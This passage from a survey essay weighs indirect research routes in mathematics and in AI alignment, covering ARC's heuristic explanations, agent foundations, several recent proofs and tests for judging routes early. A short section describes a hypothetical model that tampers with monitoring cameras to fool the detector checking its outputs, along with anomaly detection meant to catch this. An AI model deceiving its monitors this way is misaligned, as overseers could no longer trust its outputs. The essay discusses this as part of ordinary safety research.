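| A way to handle real inputs, such as requests to a chatbot | Little work so far, but the questions are now well defined |
| A precise definition of good behaviour | Very little recent work |
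| A test for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

ARC wants to watch training because explaining a finished network may be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle hide its workings just as well. ARC guesses that the advice should be a kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce the weights of the game-playing system AlphaZero. Running that program would take as long as the original training, so useful advice would also need longer descriptions that run faster. If building the explanation takes as much computation as training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice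 for avoiding catastrophe.

The last requirement in the table concerns models that deceive the detector checking their outputs. If a model tampers with the cameras that monitor it, the footage may look safe. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag this because the footage looks safe for an unusual reason. This method is optional in the plan, but without it or some substitute, a low estimate might mean only that the model is good at fooling the detector.

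### Ways the programme could fail

Besides the no-coincidence conjecture, ARC has named nearer-term tests. In its June account, ARC says that continued failure to find good toy examples of structure turned into advice would be a "huge red flag". Another test is estimating the average output of random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights and can carry out any computation. ARC thinks solving this case could be major progress towards the general principle.

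*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) describes a public contest that tests a narrower prediction. Entrants estimate the outputs of random networks with eight hidden layers, a depth at which ARC's own methods run into trouble. They may use sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid it. If the winning entries relied on sampling, that would count against ARC's view even for random networks.

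There may also be no general theory. Researchers do not know whether mechanistic methods can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones at very high accuracy, and trained networks are harder still. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. ARC answers that a failed estimate should reveal missing structure, which a better explanation can then include. For trained networks this is still a hope, and no theorem connects success on random networks to success on trained ones.

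Even a correct theory could come too late. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly and measure with experiments. ARC has kept its ambitious goal but broken it into problems with measurable results, which it can give to academics or AI models. The OpenAI model's counterexample shows that AI can already help with this work. But AI can speed up only the parts that ARC has stated precisely, and much of its plan for trained networks is still too vague. According to the June account, it will probably be years before ARC can test ways of specifying good behaviour.

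## Agent foundations: theories of idealised agents

Agent foundations is the study of how an ideal reasoner or decision-maker would behave, in settings simple enough to analyse mathematically. It usually starts without a neural network, unlike the Alignment Research Center's work, which starts with networks whose weights are random. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published an agenda for agent foundations in 2014 and was the main organisation doing this work for a decade. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024, and a few small groups and independent researchers have continued the work.

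### The rocket analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the case for such research in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world with aircraft but neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics. Beth, a mathematician, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. Alfonso expects pilots to steer as they go, and he cannot see why Beth studies cannonballs when nobody plans to reach the Moon with a cannon.

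Beth wants to know how fast one would have to fire an ideal cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. The answer is easy to find with Newton's mechanics. A ball fired horizontally falls 4.9 metres in the first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over 7.9 kilometres, so at 7.9 kilometres per second the ball keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. No real rocket flies like this, but anyone able to plot a course to the Moon could do the calculation. Beth can't do it, and she takes this as a sign that nobody is close to plotting such a course.

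She also prefers simple problems because people can prove each other wrong about them. The designer of a complicated, vaguely described rocket can answer every objection by saying the rocket won't behave that way.

Beth's cannonball stands for *tiling agents*, which modify themselves or build successors while preserving chosen properties, such as those that make them safe. The calculus she lacks stands for a missing theory of reasoning about mathematics one has not yet worked out.

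### Deconfusion

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) calls the aim of this work *deconfusion*, which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, even the best mathematicians in 1700 were confused about infinity, but since Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century, any student can learn to avoid their mistakes.

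Soares's argument has four main premises:

1. AI that is more capable than people will be so powerful that developers must aim it very precisely.
2. Present concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too vague for that.
3. Developers can build such AI without understanding it. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, and people now use birth control even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes.
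4. Small groups can clear up confusions of this kind, and other people can then learn the results quickly.

These premises support doing theory, but they do not show that it must start with idealised agents. Researchers might also clear up their confusion by studying existing systems. Soares doubted this because he thought an advanced AI built like today's systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust. The dialogue also does not explain why engineers could not launch some rockets, see where they go and correct the design. MIRI answers that the first serious failure of a very capable AI could leave no chance to try again. Someone who expects weaker systems to fail in similar but survivable ways has less reason to accept this argument.

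Soares's historical examples only partly support his argument. He cites James Clerk Maxwell, who condensed Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism into a few equations, and Archimedes, who used ideas from calculus long before anyone formalised them. Both cases show that a formal theory makes ideas easier to share and build on. But Faraday's ideas came from experiments on wires and magnets, and he had built a simple motor and a generator decades before Maxwell's equations. Soares also mentions Augustin-Louis Cauchy's rigorous treatment of calculus in the 1820s, but physicists had already used the confused version successfully for over a century. If AI is like electromagnetism, experiments on trained networks are the counterpart of Faraday's work.

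Spaceflight itself is a better example of theory coming first. Newton's *Principia* appeared 282 years before the Moon landing, though it relied on earlier observations of the planets. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* says that Newtonian mechanics was useful but far from sufficient, and dates the real development of astrodynamics, the theory of spacecraft orbits, to the 1930s.

### Logical induction

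Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, which standard probability theory does not allow. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

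*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaced this requirement with a weaker one based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, and computer programs called traders buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one, which settles the bets. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

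If the reasoner always charges 50 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader can sell a share, wait for the slow process to calculate the digit, and then sell a share in a later digit. About one in ten of the known digits is a 7, so the trader receives 50 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's price has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument: if an efficient method can find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can exploit it, so the prices must come to reflect every such pattern.

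The central result is an algorithm that meets this standard. It combines the traders into a single fund with limited risk. Each day it searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. If the permitted gain halves every day, the total stays finite. The resulting probabilities often become accurate long before a proof is available, and they are logically consistent in the limit. The algorithm can also assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without paradox.

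Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, does not choose which questions to work on, and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities.

Logical induction is a foundation that uses betting arguments to make reasoning about unproved mathematics precise. Nobody has yet translated the alignment problem into its terms, and no theorem shows that solving the problem of reasoning about unproved mathematics would settle any part of alignment. Nobody has used it to learn anything about a particular AI system either. Soares readily agreed that machine learning researchers had no practical use for it. He saw it as an advance because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

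### Natural latents

An AI system may predict the world well using concepts that match none of ours. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can guarantee that its own concepts are contained in another agent's.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, called a *latent*. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

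- **Mediation:** once one knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in the other.

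Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. Mediation means that Bob's latent contains all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Redundancy means that Alice's latent is part of this shared information, so Bob's latent must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary if the result is to hold for every mediating latent Bob could use. He could use X₁ itself, since once X₁ is known, learning it again adds nothing about X₂, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Each of X₁ and X₂ must therefore determine Alice's latent.

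The theorems hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually reveals it. If the second batch has 560 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads, but if the second has 510, the probability is only about 67%. Averaged over all outcomes, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that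 uncertainty, about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is loose but still informative.

The majority is not a natural latent, because the exact number of heads in one batch still helps to predict the other batch even when the majority is known. The bias is much closer to being one, since either batch gives a good estimate of it.

Natural latents are the closest of the three strands to a bridge. They turn one part of alignment, whether an AI's concepts contain a given human concept, into a question in probability theory that a theorem answers under stated conditions. The conditions are demanding because the agents must agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe, and many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Even if the AI's concepts do contain the human one, somebody still has to find it inside the AI and make the AI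 act on it.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, many of which people can interpret. Natural latents might explain why, but their paper does not test them on any network. Its examples are coins, dice, gases and random processes.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from a different weakness of Bayesian reasoning. As the alignment podcast AXRP (2021) explains, the true environment may not match any hypothesis the agent can consider. Standard guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct. That is unrealistic in the real world, which contains things more complex than the agent, including other agents that may predict what it will do. Pathak questions how much this matters, because a learner may not need an exact simulation of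 its environment to learn about it.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, which allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Suppose an agent has to guess a sequence of bits, where every second bit is 0 and the others follow no rule it could represent. An ordinary hypothesis would need to assign probabilities to all the bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state that every second bit is 0 and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each strategy by its average reward under the worst one in the set:

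value of a strategy = minimum, over the distributions in the set, of its expected reward.

An agent that guesses 0 for every second bit and tosses a coin for the others gets three-quarters right on average, whatever the unknown bits are. No strategy can guarantee a higher average against an opponent who chooses the unknown bits knowing the strategy but not the coin tosses.

A learning agent's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. In "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making" (Conference on Learning Theory, 2025), Appel and Kosoy derive limits on this loss. They extend a general theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to find out which hypothesis is right. According to *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the extended theory's bounds are not quite as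 tight as the original's.

Kosoy's newest result is "Ambiguous Online Learning", listed in the Conference on Learning Theory's *Conference Program* for 2026. It allows a learner to name several possible answers, as long as they include the right one and none that the true rule excludes. Over N rounds, the lowest limit a learner can guarantee on its mistakes is roughly constant, roughly √N or roughly N, depending on the set of possible rules.

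In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy plans to use the theory to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. One candidate is "physicalist superimitation", in which an AI would infer its user's goals and pursue them. The agenda is meant to connect alignment to learning theory, but no theorem connects them yet. The published regret bounds are useful as basic research in learning theory even if that connection is never made. They apply to any agent that satisfies their assumptions, but nobody has used them to establish that a deployed AI system is safe.

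### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. In 2017 it shifted most of its effort to a new programme that relied more on engineering. One aim was to find an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, one designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align. MIRI kept most of the results secret, partly because they might help others build more powerful AI. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in private.

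In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was not referring to agent foundations, whose team stayed the same size over the next two years.

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had come to doubt more strongly that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had found policymakers and the public more receptive than expected to warnings about AI. They now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theory for regulators.

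The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, doubted that its work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group. A commenter speaking for MIRI below the newsletter still judged the research worthwhile on balance. Nobody had found a barrier that ruled out its methods.

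Abram Demski, a member of the team, decided to continue his research on tiling agents, which he describes as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that he believes secrecy slowed research at MIRI by depriving it of feedback, though some colleagues disagree. His view counts against Soares's case for working in private, but it is one researcher's impression.

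The field is now small and poorly funded compared with singular learning theory. Demski asked for individual donations after a month without a job. Two charitable funds supported Wentworth and Lorell's paper. Kosoy leads a research group called CORAL while studying for a doctorate at the Technion in Israel. Her public appeal for money to hire the group's third researcher raised nothing.

### Do the ideal agents resemble real AI?

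Critics can reasonably ask why theorems about ideal agents should apply to language models. A language model has no explicit list of hypotheses, does not check its beliefs against every efficient trader, and may not consistently pursue any single goal.

Beth tells Alfonso that she is not designing a rocket. An ideal cannonball obeys the same laws as a real rocket, and the simple theory becomes more accurate as the rocket rises above the weather. Supporters of agent foundations can similarly argue that more capable AI systems will come closer to ideal reasoning, because departures from it cause errors that further training tends to remove.

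Rocket engineers can measure how thin the air is at a given height and calculate the effect of ignoring it. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a trained network is from being a logical inductor, or has shown that the distance shrinks as networks improve. A system could also become much better at its tasks without becoming more predictable in the ways that matter for safety. Natural latents are the easiest of the three strands to test, because their theorems include explicit error terms. Researchers could in principle measure how nearly a network's internal variables satisfy mediation and redundancy, then calculate how much a translation might lose.

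MIRI's 2017 programme offered another way to avoid the objection, by building AI that fits the theory. MIRI has since given up on that as its main plan, so the theory now has to apply to networks that developers train in the usual way. Kosoy hopes to prove guarantees under clear assumptions, but someone would still have to examine a real network to find out whether it meets those assumptions.

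## How to judge an indirect route early

Researchers have to decide whether to join an indirect route before anyone knows how it will end. The mathematical cases suggest five tests they could apply while the work is under way. No single test is reliable, and several would have given the wrong answer about a famous route.

### Five tests

A good first check is whether anyone has proved a theorem linking the indirect route to the original problem. Before Ribet's theorem, nobody could have concluded anything about Fermat's equation from a proof of modularity.

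The other field also needs strong tools that suit the job. Williams and the researchers working on hardness magnification both had connecting theorems, but only Williams had the tools to use one.

Small, early results in the target's field are also a good sign. By the mid-1960s, mathematicians had used étale cohomology to prove all but one of the Weil conjectures. Such results show that the translation works in practice, and they are worth having even if someone later bypasses the route.

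If a problem has known barriers, someone should be able to argue that the route avoids them. For example, an argument that relativises cannot settle P versus NP.

Finally, the route should have milestones that it could fail to meet and that outsiders can check. For example, Mulmuley and Sohoni stated their conjecture about occurrence obstructions precisely enough for three other mathematicians to refute it. Without such milestones, outsiders cannot tell slow progress from no progress, which is the problem with Grothendieck's image of the rising sea.

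### The tests at an early date

The table applies the tests using only what mathematicians knew at the time. The answers depend on the target, so each row lists its target. The target for the Langlands programme is the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody then expected the programme to help prove.

| Route, date and target | Connecting theorem | Tools | Early results | Barriers | Public milestones | Outcome |
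|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity, 1975, Fermat's Last Theorem | No | Good for listing modular forms, not for proving modularity | None | None known | Yes, any elliptic curve might have been a counterexample | Proof in 1994 |
| Modularity, 1987, Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | As in 1975, in most specialists' view | None | None known | Yes | Proof in 1994 |
| Langlands programme, 1975, Riemann hypothesis | No | Strong, but not for locating zeros | None for the zeta function | None known | Only for its own conjectures | Proof in 2026 using some of its theorems |
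| Geometric complexity theory, 2010, VP ≠ VNP | Yes | Rich theory, but no practical way to compare the counts | None for the permanent | An argument that it avoids natural proofs | Yes, the occurrence obstruction conjecture | Bypassed in 2026 |
| Williams's method, early 2010, a lower bound for NEXP | Yes | Strong | Not yet | An argument in outline | Yes, a faster algorithm for some class of circuits | Proof in 2011 |

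Early results would have been a misleading test of modularity as a route to Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1987 nobody had used it to settle a new exponent of Fermat's equation, while direct calculation had covered every exponent up to 125,000. Ribet's theorem did not turn partial progress on modularity into partial results on Fermat, because proving that some elliptic curves are modular did not rule out a solution whose curve was not one of them. Williams's theorem can give a result for one class of circuits at a time, so a long absence of results would have been a worse sign for that route.

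Judging the tools would also have misled people about the modularity conjecture. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, Wiles's eventual starting point, already existed in 1987, but most specialists still thought the conjecture was out of reach. It is much easier to see that a field has many tools than to see that one of them will work on an unsolved problem.

An early assessment would have rated geometric complexity theory too highly. The best warning was its lack of early results, since the record lower bound for the permanent came from a direct calculation rather than from the theory.

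In 1975 the proof was 51 years away, so whether the tests were wrong about the Langlands programme depends on how long one was willing to wait.

Every route in the table had some public milestone, so that test could not have ranked them. It is more useful for deciding when to leave a route. It also measures only published work, and Wiles worked on modularity in secret for seven years.

The two rows for modularity differ in only one answer, and that difference was enough to change Wiles's mind. A route that does poorly is therefore worth reassessing later, especially after somebody proves a theorem connecting it to the original problem.

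These comparisons cannot validate the tests. Five yes-or-no tests have 32 possible combinations of answers, and the table has only five rows, two of which describe the same route. With so few cases, some rule could fit them all by accident. The tests also come from the same cases. Three other recent routes provide a slightly fairer check.

### Kontsevich's missing formula

Some equations have a formula that produces nearly all their solutions. For the circle x² + y² = 1, the formula is

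x = 2t/(1 + t²), y = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²).

As t varies, this gives every point except (0, −1). Geometers call a shape *rational* if it has such a formula and almost every point comes from exactly one choice of the formula's variables. Quanta Magazine's *String Theory Inspires a Brilliant, Baffling New Math Proof* describes attempts to find out which cubic equations define rational shapes. Alfred Clebsch showed in 1866 that equations with three variables usually do, and Herbert Clemens and Phillip Griffiths showed in 1972 that those with four usually do not. Their method relied on the *Hodge structure*, an algebraic object attached to each shape. For five variables, where the solutions form a *cubic fourfold*, the Hodge structure was too complicated for the same argument.

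In 2002 Ludmil Katzarkov suggested using *mirror symmetry*, a conjectured correspondence from string theory that relates the Hodge structure of one shape to the number of curves on another, its mirror image. Maxim Kontsevich had proposed a general version in 1994, but nobody could prove it, and for years he was not interested in Katzarkov's application. When he listened in 2018, he saw that they could count curves on the fourfold itself and would not need mirror symmetry to be true. The counts would divide the Hodge structure into pieces, which they called atoms.

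Kontsevich presented this plan in Moscow in 2019. He warned that he had no formula for how the atoms change when one modifies the fourfold, but some listeners thought the proof was nearly finished. When no proof appeared, they began to doubt that he had one. Hiroshi Iritani, who was in the audience, proved a version of the missing formula in July 2023, and Kontsevich's team spent two more years refining it. In August 2025, *Birational Invariants from Hodge Structures and Quantum Multiplication* (Katzarkov, Kontsevich and colleagues, 2025) proved that a "very general" cubic fourfold, meaning any outside a countable collection of special families, is not rational.

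The test of public milestones worked well here. Observers could learn little from the years without a proof, but the missing formula was something definite they could watch for. It also gave Iritani a problem to solve, though Kontsevich did not know that Iritani was working on it.

Experts in the target field found the proof very hard to follow. In December 2025, participants in one reading group still felt lost on major details after eleven 90-minute sessions. But other mathematicians were using the method within months. Guéré (2026), in *On the irrationality of cubic fourfolds*, proved that if a smooth cubic fourfold is rational, the main part of its Hodge structure matches that of a K3 surface, a well-studied kind of surface. This match uses fractions as coefficients. In October, *Integral Hodge structures and atoms of fourfolds* (2026) strengthened the result to whole-number coefficients,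 using an invariant that does not refer explicitly to atoms. It treated the 2025 theorem as proved.

### Talagrand's convexity problem

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Adding a set to itself, by taking all sums of two of its points, can fill in holes and dents. For example, take the ring of points in the plane whose distance from the centre is between 1 and 2. It is not convex, but the sums of two of its points fill the whole disc of radius 4.

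In 1995 Michel Talagrand asked whether something similar happens in every dimension. Suppose a point chosen from the standard normal distribution lands in a set A with probability greater than 2/3. Is there a number q, the same for every such set in every dimension, such that adding q copies of A produces a set containing a convex region with probability at least 1/2? According to Scientific American's *‘Sensational’ proof topples decades-old geometry problem*, Talagrand did not believe such a q could exist and hoped somebody would find a counterexample.

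*On creating convexity in high dimensions* (Johnston, 2025) ruled out a stronger version that allows only weighted averages of points in A. A proof would therefore have to use the fact that sums also make the set larger.

In the summer of 2025, Antoine Song translated Talagrand's question into probability. He proved it equivalent to asking whether every random vector with mean zero and tails roughly no heavier than normal in any direction can be written as the sum of a fixed number of standard normal vectors. The normal vectors may depend on each other, which makes many more sums possible. For example, if G is a standard normal vector, so is −G, and the two always add up to zero.

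*On Talagrand's Convexity Conjecture* (Hua, Song and Tudose, May 2026) proves that three normal vectors are enough after rescaling by a fixed factor. The argument starts with a random vector X that is less spread out than a standard normal vector G, meaning that the average of f(X) is at most the average of f(G) for every convex function f.

1. A classical theorem makes it possible to pair X with G so that, once X is known, the average of G is X.
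2. Among all such pairings, they choose one that maximises a kind of entropy. Given X, the distribution of G is then at least as concentrated as a normal distribution, in a precise sense.
3. A theorem from optimal transport, the study of efficient ways to turn one distribution into another, then helps to show that G − X is a sum of two standard normal vectors, G₁ + G₂.
4. So X = G − G₁ − G₂, which is a sum of three standard normal vectors because −G₁ and −G₂ are also standard normal.

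Song's route did well on the tests from the beginning. It used an exact equivalence, the kind of auxiliary problem Polya preferred, and probability theory already had most of the tools. Assaf Naor of Princeton heard Song describe the translation in December 2025 and correctly expected a full proof to follow soon. For Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, specialists had a connecting theorem but still expected a long wait.

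GPT-5.5 Pro gave Hua and Song a proof of the step Song could not complete, but Stefan Tudose had independently found a more general one, and the three used his. Their proof works by contradiction, so it does not show how to build the convex region. Talagrand had asked for a construction, and in September *A constructive solution to Talagrand's Gaussian convexification problem* (2026) supplied one.

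### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers without common factors for which a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, their product is 30, and 128 is about 30^1.43. The conjecture is that, for any fixed exponent greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

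In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that claimed a proof. They rely on his *inter-universal Teichmüller theory* (IUT), which is meant to compare number systems that share their multiplication but not their addition, in order to bound the height h of certain elliptic curves. The height measures how large the numbers in a curve's equation are. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) describes the essential claim as an equality between h and N times h, up to a small error e, where N is large. If Nh ≤ h + e, then h ≤ e/(N − 1), so the height cannot be large.

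Mathematicians disagree about whether Mochizuki has established this comparison. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that by the end of 2017 only people close to him had vouched for the proof. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto in March 2018. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they conclude that there is no proof and that small changes will not rescue the strategy. They object to the argument for one statement, Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki rejects their criticism, and his institute's journal published his papers in 2021. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that Mochizuki's theory is a special case of Joshi's own broader theory and that the original papers lack a quantitative ingredient.

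Lean could settle the matter but has not yet done so. In April 2026 Mochizuki's effort was early in the first of five planned stages. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes a separate effort, whose members were still suspending judgement in July. Many of them could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the preceding theorem, though they did not rule out that they had failed to understand the argument.

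Someone else may reach the target first by another route. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other results. A day later, Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that he had released only the statements, with a placeholder in Lean where each proof should be. A proof that does not use IUT would settle the conjecture, but it would not show whether Mochizuki's argument is correct.

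Inference (2019) contrasts Mochizuki's IUT papers with the proofs by Wiles and Grigori Perelman, whose ideas experts recognised as new before anyone had finished checking the proofs. But experts also struggled with Kontsevich's proof about cubic fourfolds, so difficulty alone is a poor reason to dismiss a route. A better test is whether people outside the original group can use the method to prove something else. For Kontsevich's method, this took seven months. After fourteen years, IUT has not led to a comparable result that mathematicians generally accept.

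### Three theories of when to persist

Philosophers have asked similar questions about science in general. Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), describes a programme as a core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they can change. A programme is *progressive* if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away failures. After 2016, for example, researchers in geometric complexity theory turned from occurrence obstructions to multiplicity obstructions. Lakatos would ask whether this change led to anything new. The change produced some small examples but no better bound for the permanent.

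Lakatos set no time limit. He accepted that a degenerating programme could recover and that staying with it could be rational. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no deadline permits any decision. Lakatos replied that scientists may take the risk as long as they keep an honest public record of how each programme is doing. This requirement is close to the test of public milestones.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separates accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos tended to treat together. He argues that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but may pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if its total is still small. This standard fits Song's translation, which had a short record but immediately made an old problem easier. It would not have justified pursuing modularity in 1987, when progress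 on the conjecture was slow. Laudan also does not say exactly how to count problems, weigh a famous one against a minor one, or choose the period over which to measure the rate. A two-year-old theory that goes from one result to three has tripled its output, but this is weak evidence of how it will do over the next ten years.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman are more sceptical of measuring progress at all. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps leading to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so rewarding apparent closeness to it can lead a search into a dead end. Their evidence includes an experiment, published in 2011, that evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. Selecting the robots that finished nearest the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting robots that ended up somewhere new solved it in 39 of 40.

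The result depends on the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, so that robots could wander away indefinitely, selecting for novelty solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Mathematics is more like the open maze, because there is no limit to the new theories one could develop. Stanley and Lehman recommend following what is interesting, but they cannot specify in advance what will count as interesting. Their argument fits the early history of modularity, which number theorists studied for its own sake. It fits Wiles less well, because he chose to work on modularity after Ribet had connected it to a particular goal, and for that reason.

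### Remembered successes

All these arguments rely heavily on famous examples, and historians are more likely to write about routes that succeeded. Suppose 100 routes have a connecting theorem and 10 of them reach their target. If people remember all 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, they will think 10 out of 19 routes succeeded (53%), when the true figure is 10%.

This bias also affects the choice of tests. If nearly every forgotten failure also had a connecting theorem, having one would not distinguish good routes from bad ones. The only bypassed route in the table is geometric complexity theory, and people remember it partly because its target was so important. Well-known failures also tend to have had some later use. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether. The theory was wrong, but it led Peter Guthrie Tait to classify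 knots, and mathematicians still tell the story because knot theory became a successful subject.

One remedy would be to list every route researchers were pursuing in a field at a fixed date, then find out what happened to each. Nobody appears to have done this for indirect routes in mathematics. Studies of large numbers of ordinary papers come closest, because they do not start from famous successes.

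In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analysed about 6.4 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry published between 1934 and 2008. They linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same abstract, grouped the chemicals into clusters, and called a link between different clusters a bridge. More than 60% of the papers made no new links. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but Foster and colleagues estimated that the extra citations did not make up for the higher risk of having nothing to publish. Winners of major prizes took such risks more often. An individual scientist may therefore have good reason to avoid bridges that would benefit the field, unless they are aiming for exceptional success.

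In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan measured how long novel research takes to be recognized. They searched about 660,000 research articles from 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and found at least one such pair in about 11% of them. Over 15 years, the most novel articles were more likely than others to rank in the top 1% by citations, though their citation counts also varied more. Over the first three years, they were less likely to rank in the top 1%. Someone who applies the test of early results after only two or three years would therefore tend to reject some of the best novel work.

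In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance from research to practical use by following chains of citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. Among articles with at least one citation, 80% eventually led to a patent, and 61% of patents led back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps, and mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

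These figures show that indirect links are common, but not that the inventions depended on the research. If each article cites 20 others, following citations back four steps can lead to up to 160,000 articles, and most of them will have contributed little. All three studies also leave out attempts that led to no publication, so they reduce the bias towards success without removing it. None of them measures whether researchers reached a target they had named in advance.

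### The four alignment agendas

The tests need some adjustment for alignment. Nobody has proved a barrier that rules out the direct attack on alignment, so the column for barriers covers known obstacles of any kind. Early results count only if they concern trained AI systems.

| Agenda | Connecting theorem | Tools | Early results | Known obstacles | Public milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | For Bayesian learning, not for alignment | Strong in theory, but hard to apply to large networks | Reduced style bias in a reward model | Can distinguish solutions with equal loss, but not good ones from bad ones | Yes, retraining experiments |
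| Debate | For idealised debaters and judges | Strong | Kept an AI judge reliable for longer during training | Answers obfuscated arguments if the honest argument is stable | Yes, tests with people and AI judges |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | None for trained networks | Mostly still to be developed | Some estimates of rare outputs in small transformers | Avoids the need to sample rare events, so far mainly in random networks | Yes, several that ARC named in advance |
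| Agent foundations | For one question about concepts | Probability and learning theory | None | No measure of how far real networks are from ideal agents | Few |

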